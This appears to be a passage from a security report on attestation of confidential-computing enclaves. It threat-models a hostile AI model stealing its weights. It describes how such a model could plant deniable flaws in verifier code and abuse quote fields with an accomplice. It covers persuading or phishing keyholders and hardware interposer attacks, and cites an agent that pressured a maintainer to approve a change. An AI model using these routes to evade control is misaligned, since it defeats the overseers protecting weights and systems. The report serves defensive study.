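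The measurement also missed some inputs. The enclave loaded some configuration settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code under a valid report. The hypervisor also supplied unmeasured tables describing the virtual machine's hardware, which a malicious hypervisor could have used to give a fake device access to private memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables at startup. Trail of Bits regards the 28 problems as implementation errors rather than flaws in enclaves themselves, but expects other developers to repeat them. Tests that deliberately supply bad inputs would have revealed many of them.

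*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists two more cases, both rated critical. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty, so nothing tied the report to the connection. Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, generated policies that failed to detect some substitutions of one program image for another.

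The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a fuller check. The app has AMD's root key, revocation lists and minimum version numbers built in. It also rejects software on a separate revocation list, which Meta publishes every three hours and which expires after 24 hours. Building values into the app stops an attacker on the network from supplying false ones, but a higher minimum version presumably doesn't take effect until users update the app.

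A verifier can check a program's inputs as well as its software at launch. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, adds a running hash of every input that enters the protected program. Users who know what they sent can compute the expected hash and detect anything the host added. The hashing slowed the training of a small language model by only 0.47%. But the verifier has to know all the inputs, which rules out an agent that reads arbitrary web pages. The method also doesn't address harm that follows from expected inputs, such as a hostile model misbehaving on the user's own prompt.

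### Relay attacks on attested connections

Binding a quote to a connection proved harder than the other checks. The research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar shows that a whole family of designs fails to do it.

Most encrypted web traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS). A connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client also learns what software the server is running.

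Suppose the key server in the running example tries to open such a connection to the developer's enclave, but an attacker answers. The attacker opens a second connection to the real enclave and passes along the key server's challenge. The enclave returns a genuine, fresh quote, which the attacker forwards to the key server. If nothing ties the quote to the key server's connection, every check passes, and the key server sends the weight key to the attacker.

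Forwarding encrypted traffic does no harm by itself. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that if the handshake still ends inside the approved enclave, the connection's keys stay there too. The connection is unsafe if it ends at a machine whose contents the attacker can read. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how the attacker can keep using the real service to produce the answers, so the client may notice nothing unusual.

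Relay and diversion attacks have different requirements, though news coverage has used the terms loosely. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a working draft, defines diversion as an attack by someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world. A relay attacker instead needs the material that ties a quote to a connection, such as a TLS private key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a companion paper by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, found diversion attacks on Intel's attested TLS design and on a proposed internet standard. The later work looked for relay attacks on a version with those diversion attacks fixed.

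Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of tying the quote to the connection. Four put a single item in the quote:

- the random number from the client's TLS handshake
- a separate random number for attestation
- the server's public key
- an "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message

The other three combine these items. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol's logic for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

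A random number alone fails because the attacker can pass it on, as in the example. A public key is better, since the attacker also needs the matching private key. But if the private key leaks, or if someone outside the enclave supplied it, the attacker can pose as the enclave.

These designs send the quote during the handshake. The key that encrypts the client's data depends on every handshake message up to the server's last, including the quote, so the quote can't contain a value derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the quote after the handshake, when it can include such a value. Trail of Bits also recommends attesting to a value derived from the handshake.

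The published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, scores 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, but the researchers found the weakness elsewhere too:

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March |
| Prototype adopted by a Confidential Computing Consortium group | Its maintainers archived it in July |
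| Proposed internet standard | Its authors withdrew the draft in July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July; the researchers' September draft still lists it as vulnerable |
| Privasys, a confidential computing vendor | Moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Meta's system for WhatsApp | The September draft still lists it as vulnerable |

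The researchers' July slides listed Meta's system as using only the TLS random number. Meta now describes a report that also covers the enclave's public key, which is an improvement but still falls within the seven methods. In *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, Cocos AI's developers accept the finding and plan a redesign. For existing users, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware current, but no complete workaround.

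Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with the 5.9 for Fabricked and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Their draft is not an IETF position, and scores for such different flaws are only a rough guide. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the researchers broke one way of binding a quote to a connection and left the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, a vendor that says its own architecture avoids the problem. He is right about the hardware, but that doesn't help a developer whose key server has sent the weight key to the wrong machine.

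The severity of the flaw depends on how an attacker could get the TLS private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, this requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues maintain that relays are possible without physical access, since a software flaw or poor random numbers could also expose the key.

This disagreement matters less for a hostile model. The TLS key is in the memory of the model's virtual machine, so a model that controls the operating system there could read it. The model would also need an accomplice on the network and a way to send the key out. Meta's design creates a new key pair for each request, so the model would have to send each key while the client was still waiting. Over a slow covert channel that could take minutes, and most clients would have given up by then.

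But a model in that position has an easier option. It can put the accomplice's public key in the quote's data field, which it can fill in itself, as described earlier. Requesting the quote after the handshake doesn't prevent this, since the accomplice can send the model the value derived from its own connection. That fix works against an outsider as long as the enclave's software is honest. If the workload is hostile, the developer must also keep the model from requesting quotes, for instance by reserving that ability for a more privileged layer of the virtual machine. A model with no tools and no control of its operating system couldn't carry out either version of the attack.

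### From source code to reference value

A verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is a hash of code that somebody wrote, reviewed and compiled. If that code has a backdoor, the measurement will still match and the quote will be true, so even a verifier that makes every check correctly will accept the code.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May 2026. This self-reported figure covers all merged code, so it is weak evidence of who wrote any particular component. If verifier code were 1% of the total, either people or Claude could have written all of it and the overall figure could still be 80%.

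If a model writes most of a developer's code, some of that code may end up in the software that measures or checks the model. Suppose the model leaves a flaw that nobody else knows about in the loader, and the developer publishes the hash of the flawed loader as the reference value. The verifier will then accept the flawed loader and reject a corrected one until someone updates the value.

Such a flaw could look like an ordinary bug. WhatsApp's app read a patch level from the wrong place, and Cocos AI's software accepted an empty field. There is no sign that either mistake was deliberate. A reviewer who found the same mistake in code written by a model would have trouble telling whether the model intended it, and the model could agree to fix it and try something else later. It seems wise to have people write the verifier, which is small compared with an inference server, and to test it heavily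 with quotes it should reject.

*TrustMee* (2026) describes a system in which the attested enclave supplies the code for verifying its own evidence. This could spare the verifier from maintaining separate code for every platform, and according to the paper's analysis, it can be secure. But if the workload is hostile, the verifier would need a party other than the workload to vouch for that code.

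In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, argued that reading the source code is not enough, because computers run the binary that a compiler makes from it. He described a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick. The compiler also recognises its own source and inserts both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He could then delete both tricks from the source, because anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would use the old binary and get another compromised compiler.

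In attestation, the reference value could be the hash of a binary that does things that aren't in its source code. To cause this, a hostile model would need influence over the build tools, which it might have if it worked as a coding agent with access to the build server.

Reproducible builds deal with a simpler version of the problem. If compiling the same source always produces the same binary, outsiders can compile it and compare hashes, which would expose a single compromised build server. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards this but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Reproducibility also wouldn't stop Thompson's attack if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because they would all get the same compromised binary.

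David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) answers Thompson by bringing in a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary and *s* its source, and write *C*(*s*) for the binary that a compiler *C* produces from *s*. In the simplest case *A* compiled itself, so *A* = *A*(*s*). An unrelated compiler *T* then does the following:

*X* = *T*(*s*), then *Y* = *X*(*s*)

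The bits of *X* will differ from those of *A* because *T* generates code differently. But both come from the same source, so they should behave identically if *A* is a faithful build of it. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so *Y* should equal *A* bit for bit. If it doesn't, either *A* contains something that isn't in its source or the build isn't reproducible.

If they match, *A* corresponds to its source unless *T* contains the same trick. The method is practical because *T* can have plenty of other faults, and Wheeler applied it to the widely used GCC compiler. His defence relies on the difficulty of planting matching tricks in two unrelated compilers, which would become easier if the same AI model helped to write both.

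A public transparency log makes it harder for a developer to give one customer a special version of its software. The developer submits the hash of each release to the log, and clients refuse software that isn't in it. Meta uses a log run by the internet company Cloudflare and makes the logged binaries available to eligible researchers, but it keeps model weights and system prompts private. Meta acknowledges that the log has no Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that helps outsiders detect changes to past entries. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to maintain the log honestly.

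| Problem | Reproducible builds | Diverse double-compiling | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One build server alters the program | Expose it when outsiders rebuild | Doesn't test for it | Keeps a record for later investigation |
| Every builder uses the same compromised compiler | Miss it | Exposes it, if the second compiler is free of the same trick | Keeps a record |
| One customer receives a special version | Expose it only if someone examines that version | Doesn't test for it | Makes the version visible, or clients refuse it |
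| The source itself contains a hidden flaw | Miss it | Misses it | Keeps a record |

The last row is the most worrying for AI-written code. A model that can make a flaw in the source look like correct code doesn't need Thompson's trick, and all three defences would confirm that the flawed program is the official one. Only review, testing and the people who approve the reference value can catch the flaw.

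### When several verifiers agree

A relying party could ask several verifiers and release the key only if they all accept the quote. How much this helps depends on whether the verifiers can fail together.

If a developer runs three copies of one verifier inside the same type of enclave as the server they check, a flaw in the verifier's code affects all three. A flaw in the enclave hardware might let an attacker both fake the server's quote and tamper with the verifiers. If three organisations instead each write their own verifier, run it on different hardware and compute the reference values from their own builds, an attacker would usually have to find a separate flaw in each.

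Let *c* be the chance that all the verifiers share a flaw that lets a particular false quote through. If they don't share one, let *q* be the chance that any given verifier has such a flaw of its own, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them accept the quote is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

The table compares three cases in which a single verifier has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| | One verifier | Two | Three |
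|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies (*c* = 5%, *q* = 0) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly independent (*c* = 1%, *q* = 4.04%) | 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Fully independent (*c* = 0, *q* = 5%) | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |

With only a few verifiers, even a small shared risk makes up most of the total risk. In the middle row, the third verifier barely lowers the total, and adding more could never bring it below 1%.

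The same arithmetic shows that agreement among copies of a verifier should provide little reassurance. Suppose the relying party starts with a 10% suspicion that the quote is false, and that verifiers accept every true quote and 5% of false ones. After one acceptance, the suspicion should fall to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. Two more acceptances from identical copies leave it at 0.6%, because the copies were certain to give the same answer. Three acceptances from fully independent verifiers would lower it to about 0.001%.

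Systems built by separate organisations with separate code can still share a flaw. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys each had products with the relay flaw, because they had all chosen to attest during the handshake. Several human teams might also use the same AI model to write or review their verifiers. A mistake that the model tends to make could then appear in all of them, and a hostile model could put it there on purpose. Ten copies of that model reviewing the code would tend to miss the same mistakes, just as ten copies of a verifier would share its flaws.

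Chip makers often run the verification service for their own products. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated a Google cloud server with one service from Intel and another from NVIDIA, but these check different parts of the machine, so neither part gets a second, independent check. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants cloud providers to allow remote attestation of the entire trusted computing base and to collaborate on open protocols, which would make it easier for outsiders to run their own verifiers.

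A quote forged with a stolen attestation key would pass every independent verifier, because they would all be checking the same quote. A relying party needs separate evidence to reduce that risk. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to the expected organisation. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised hosts for a similar purpose, so that a key stolen from another AMD machine isn't enough to pass verification.

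Requiring unanimity also increases wrongful rejections. If each of three independent verifiers wrongly rejects 1% of good quotes, the relying party will turn away about 3% of good servers. It could accept two votes out of three instead, but if each verifier has a 5% chance of accepting a false quote, the relying party's chance of accepting one would rise from 0.0125% to about 0.7%.

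## The people who hold keys and approve changes

Independent verifiers still all accept whatever certain people have signed or approved. According to *TrustMee*, a verifier accepts a false state only if something fails in the enclave, the cryptography, the certificate system, the freshness check or the policy. People run the certificate system and write the policy. A hostile model that can't break the chip might try to get one of these people to act for it. That person could be honest and approve the wrong thing by mistake, and the signature would still be valid.

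### What each role could make the system accept

The table assumes that one person in each role can act without anyone else's approval.

| People | What one dishonest or deceived person could make the system accept | How far the damage reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's signing staff | Quotes from an enclave that doesn't exist | Everyone who relies on that maker's chips |
| Firmware release team | Tampered firmware with a valid signature and a current version number | Every machine that installs it |
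| Cloud administrators | A forged quote from a host with an unpatched flaw, or a network route that the model shouldn't have | One machine or data centre |
| Approvers of reference values | Any program whose measurement they add to the list | One developer's enclaves |
| Holders of key shares | Nothing, if the developer has split the key; otherwise any use of it | Whatever the key protects |

The chip maker's staff could do the most harm. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists, as one assumption behind current enclaves, that nobody, including the manufacturer, knows the secret from which a chip's keys derive. But according to *TEE Anchor*, the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, which is how it can certify the key. For example, when an operator registers a server with several processors, Intel's registration service stores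 the platform's root provisioning keys and later uses them to derive the public keys it certifies, according to Intel's documentation.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that the protocol doesn't stop a chip maker and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. Those attestations wouldn't necessarily let them decrypt a genuine enclave's ongoing computation. In the running example they wouldn't need to, because the key server would send the weight key to the fake enclave.

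The same staff also influence which machines count as up to date. The security vendor Fortanix explains that Intel's patch-level information depends on the same root certificate as its quotes. Someone who could sign under that root could presumably list a flawed version as current.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer*, describe the result as trading trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". Using two vendors helps a researcher who wants to prove a result and can run the computation on both. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that a compromise of Intel's supply chain wouldn't invalidate proofs made on AMD hardware, or the reverse. But a developer who puts secret weights on both kinds of machine gives staff at either vendor a chance to steal them.

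The people who approve reference values are probably the easiest way for a hostile model to get around attestation. They work for the developer and may deal with the model's code every day. If they approve a single added hash, the software it matches will pass attestation without any forgery.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI can persuade people. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

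The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

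The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI system had been writing 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

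The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

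### What experiments show about AI-written phishing

Phishing is closer to what a keyholder would face, because the attacker wants one action and doesn't need to change anyone's opinions. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click a link. Messages written by human experts and fully automated messages each got 54%, and AI-written messages with some human help got 56%.

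If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, and the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is also older than its publication date suggests, since the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), already reports the same number of participants. The experiment therefore can't show how well current models would do.

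Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their system took an email address, searched for public information about its owner and wrote a personal message. According to Phishing Tackle, a security training company, personal messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) reports that the participants were employees of a German university, so the result applies to people at work and not just to survey volunteers. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes another university study of 9,000 people, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications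 professionals.

Personal messages may also be harder for defenders to spot. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a survey in which participants knew they were looking at AI-written phishing. They were more likely to say they would click on the most personal messages, although wrong or vague details raised suspicion. As the messages became more personal, participants who wouldn't click became less likely to report them rather than delete them. The survey measured only what participants said they would do. But a keyholder who deletes a suspicious message without reporting it lets the attacker try again without penalty, and this made most of the difference in the earlier calculation about persistence.

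### How far this carries over to trained staff

A chat about government policy is very different from a request to sign firmware. Hackenburg's participants had chosen to take part, and agreeing with the persuader cost them at most £1. A release engineer has a written procedure and colleagues to consult, and could lose their job. The researchers caution that persuasion may work differently when more is at stake.

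The procedure probably offers more protection than the engineer's ability to resist argument. If the rule is to compare two hashes and refuse when they differ, a model with a persuasive case for the new firmware would still need the engineer to break the rule, and other people can check whether the engineer followed it. None of these experiments measured how often trained staff break such a rule. In July 2026, an agent in test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pressured an open-source maintainer to approve a change, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

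The attacker can ask a keyholder for something that looks routine, or argue that an emergency justifies an exception, so it has no need to ask them openly to betray the company. Security updates provide a good excuse, because a slow response to a known flaw is dangerous. An organisation that trains its staff to patch quickly has to make sure they don't skip the usual checks.

Clicking a link might give an attacker somebody's password or control of a laptop, but how close that brings the attacker to getting a change approved depends on what else the approval requires. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where two of the large study's researchers work, reports their advice to plan on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

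### Keys that no single person can use

One common protection is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and makes signatures internally, so staff can use the key but can't copy it. This protects the key from theft, but an HSM will still sign malicious firmware if authorized staff request the signature.

An organisation can therefore require several people to approve each use of a key. The simplest way is a rule in the signing software, but whoever administers the software may be able to change the rule. A threshold signature scheme instead enforces the requirement mathematically, by dividing the key into shares so that, for instance, any signature needs at least three of the five holders. The complete key never has to exist in one place.

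Organisations use their most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed meeting. The best-documented example protects the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into addresses. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires seven people in four roles. An administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, two safe controllers give access to the equipment, and three of seven "crypto officers" bring physical keys to the deposit boxes that hold the activation material. Nobody may hold more than one role, and background checks recur at least every five years.

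IANA calculates that if 5% of these trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be less than one in a million. Requiring three of the seven crypto officers wouldn't achieve that by itself, since at that rate at least three of the seven would be dishonest about 0.4% of the time. Most of the protection comes from also needing people in other roles.

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the material for signing is ready a month or two in advance and that external auditors attend. IANA broadcast its August 2026 ceremony live and posted the audit footage afterwards (*Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). Its website also names the officers and key-share holders (*Trusted Community Representatives*). Publicity makes it harder for insiders to cheat, but publishing the names also gives a persuasive attacker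 a list of people to approach.

A ceremony suits a key that people use a few times a year, such as a chip maker's root key. It would be too slow for urgent firmware fixes, and it wouldn't work for the key server in the running example, which has to release keys automatically whenever a server starts. The developer could still require several people to approve any change to the key server's policy.

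### How much a threshold helps

Suppose that five people hold shares, that any three can approve a change, and that an attacker has a chance *p* of winning over each of them, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds by winning over three, four or five, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* = 10%, this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. With *p* = 30%, it is about 16%. The 10% figure may be optimistic, because *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts human susceptibility in phishing simulations at roughly 9% to 20%. At the 54% click rate that Heiding and colleagues measured, the formula gives 57%, which is worse than having one keyholder. This happens whenever *p* is above 50%, because the advantage of having five people to target then outweighs the difficulty of having to fool three.

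Requiring more approvals makes an attack harder, but it also makes it more likely that the organisation can't act when it needs to:

| Approvals needed out of five | Attack succeeds if *p* is 10% | Attack succeeds if *p* is 30% | Too few holders available, if each is away 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 83% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 3% | 8% |
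| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 41% |

Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, used the rule in the second row. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's account, describes how North Korean attackers posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025, met Drift's staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then tricked two of the five people with signing rights into approving transactions that gave the attackers control. On 1 April 2026 the attackers stole about $285 million, mostly within minutes. The law firm recommends requiring approval from a majority of signers and waiting 24 to 72 hours before executing a transaction, so that somebody has time to stop a mistake.

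The figures in the table also assume that each keyholder gives in or refuses independently of the others, and an attacker will try to fool them all at once. Suppose each holder still has a 10% chance of giving in, but half of that comes from a single argument or faked screen that would fool everyone. The attacker's chance against a three-of-five rule rises from 0.9% to about 5%. If the whole 10% comes from such a shared deception, the attacker's chance is 10%, the same as with one keyholder.

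Something like this happened in February 2025 at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which lost $1.5 billion. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* notes that Bybit required three signatures. But all the signers used the same web interface, and Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the attackers had compromised it. The attackers didn't have to persuade the signers, who thought they were authorising routine transfers when they were giving away control of a wallet.

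Trail of Bits recommends checking each transaction with a second program on a separate, secure computer and comparing the hashes byte by byte. Similarly, each approver of a reference value could reproduce the build on their own machine. If they all rely on the same AI-written summary of the changes, a single false summary could mislead them all. An approver who receives a request by email should confirm it through a channel that the sender didn't supply, such as a phone number already on file.

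Replacing some of the people with AI reviewers might make the approvers less alike, but it could also add a weaker approver. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found that AI email agents with poorly chosen instructions could miss more than 97% of phishing messages.

Delays guard against mistakes of every kind, but they conflict with the need to patch quickly. An organisation could reduce the conflict by making it easier to restrict access than to extend it. One person might be allowed to revoke a key, raise a minimum version or stop a server immediately, because an employee deceived into doing so would cause an outage but leak nothing. Adding a reference value or opening a network route would require several people and a waiting period.

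### Keeping the model away from keyholders

The model can't persuade the people who approve changes if it has no way to reach them. The developer can block the model's tools from email and chat, withhold those people's names from it, and have them sign on computers where the model isn't available.

A model is useful only if people read what it writes, so it will always have contact with its users. If a million people use a model and it has a one in 100,000 chance of talking each of them into helping it, about ten will help on average. Training staff wouldn't prevent this. But users don't need any authority over keys or policies, and the few people who have that authority don't need to discuss their decisions with the model. A helper without authority would still have to deceive the keyholders, or might help in some other way, such as by giving the model's allies physical access to a server.

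The separation is hardest to maintain inside the developer's own company. If the model writes much of the code, the people who approve that code have to read its work, and the model could put persuasive arguments in comments and descriptions of changes. Reviewers could look at the code and test results first and see the model's explanation only if they ask for it, though this would slow them down and they might miss an honest warning. Before the model has a chance to argue for a change, they could also agree on what would make them reject it.

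Limiting the model to short, fixed forms should also help, but it would only remove the model's advantage over people. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI systems, the systems lost that advantage but were still as persuasive as elite debaters who had spent about 16 hours preparing.

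## Physical access and the making of the chip

A data-centre technician may have no authority to sign firmware or approve a reference value, but can open a server and add a part to it. The designer or the manufacturer could also have altered the chip before any customer used it.

The processor encrypts what it writes to main memory because the memory modules are separate parts, and anyone who can reach the wires connecting them to the processor can record the traffic or interfere with it. The usual tool is an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the processor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke server enclaves with four cheap interposers. These attacks were possible because of a decision Intel and AMD made when they extended enclaves to large amounts of memory.

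### What large enclaves gave up

Intel's original SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, kept memory contents secret, detected changes to them (integrity), and detected when somebody had put old data back in place of new (freshness). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. If somebody prevents a new entry, the old one still reads as valid text.

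To ensure freshness, the processor keeps a counter for each block of memory and raises it at every write. The counters don't all fit on the chip, so most are stored in memory and protected by further counters, forming a tree whose top few counters stay on the chip. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each extra level of this tree covers eight times as much memory. But each level also takes up storage and adds another memory access.

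Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster*, a summary of one of the four attacks, give the increase in protected memory as 512 MB to 1 TB. That is a factor of 2,048, so the tree would have needed about four more levels (8³ is only 512, and 8⁴ is 4,096). Intel dropped the tree instead. Its server processors encrypt memory roughly like this:

*C* = E( *K*, *a*, *P* )

Here *P* is the data, *a* is its address, *K* is the key and *C* is the ciphertext that goes into memory. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches memory can see when a value repeats and, with enough knowledge of the program, can sometimes work out the value. An attacker can also save an old ciphertext and put it back later, and it will still decrypt correctly.

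Johnson and colleagues set out what this costs against an attacker with physical access:

| Protection | Original SGX | Large-memory SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data |
| Integrity | Yes | No |
| Freshness | Yes | No |

The large version uses other means, such as access checks in the processor, to keep all three protections against software attacks. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP make the same tradeoff, and a confidential virtual machine big enough for a language model depends on it. Some researchers want to reverse it. *SecScale* (2024) proposes a server enclave that would restore freshness, but it would require new hardware.

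### Four cheap attacks

| Attack | Memory type | Reported cost | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory accesses |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

WireTap and Battering RAM could both be used to steal SGX attestation keys, but only on older servers with DDR4 memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the costs of both attacks. Extending such attacks to DDR5 mattered because the latest Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines use that memory, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation depends on those virtual machines, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

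TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, did the most damage to attestation. Earlier work had priced a similar set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang's team built theirs from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, which the threat model for enclaves already assumes.

The team watched an Intel enclave make signatures and recovered its key from the repeated ciphertexts. This key is one step above the attestation key in the certificate chain, and Intel's infrastructure certifies it. The researchers could use it to certify their own attestation keys and then sign any SGX or TDX quote, on any processor. The compromised machine was fully patched and had Intel's best attestation status, so even a verifier that required a strict minimum version would have accepted the forgeries.

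The false TDX quote also defeated GPU attestation. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but without a trustworthy TDX quote there was no assurance about which machine the GPU was in. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor didn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide ciphertext from someone tapping the memory bus.

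DDRop, by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, followed in September 2026. TEE.fail only read memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so, which an operator might notice. DDRop's board works at full speed and drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the board takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack runs in software. The $159 cost excludes labour and research, but the team has published its designs, so a later attacker wouldn't have to repeat most of that work.

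On Intel TDX, the attack gave the researchers' own virtual machine access to any address in memory. They could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its contents and put everything back without changing its attestation. They could also give a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the TDX module then issued a valid report containing that measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe this as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited.

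TDX's stronger mode, which Intel calls cryptographic integrity, stopped the attack on other customers' virtual machines but not the forged measurement, because of how it checks memory. Intel (2026) explains that this mode stores a check value of 28 or 29 bits beside each block of memory. The check value depends on the ciphertext, the address, a key and some status bits, but not on when the processor wrote the block, so old data still passes with its old check value. The mode also uses space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so turning it on makes memory somewhat less reliable.

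### Outside the threat model

Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as flaws to fix. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) by stating only that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and keeps the same position. Intel had declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM. It advised relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

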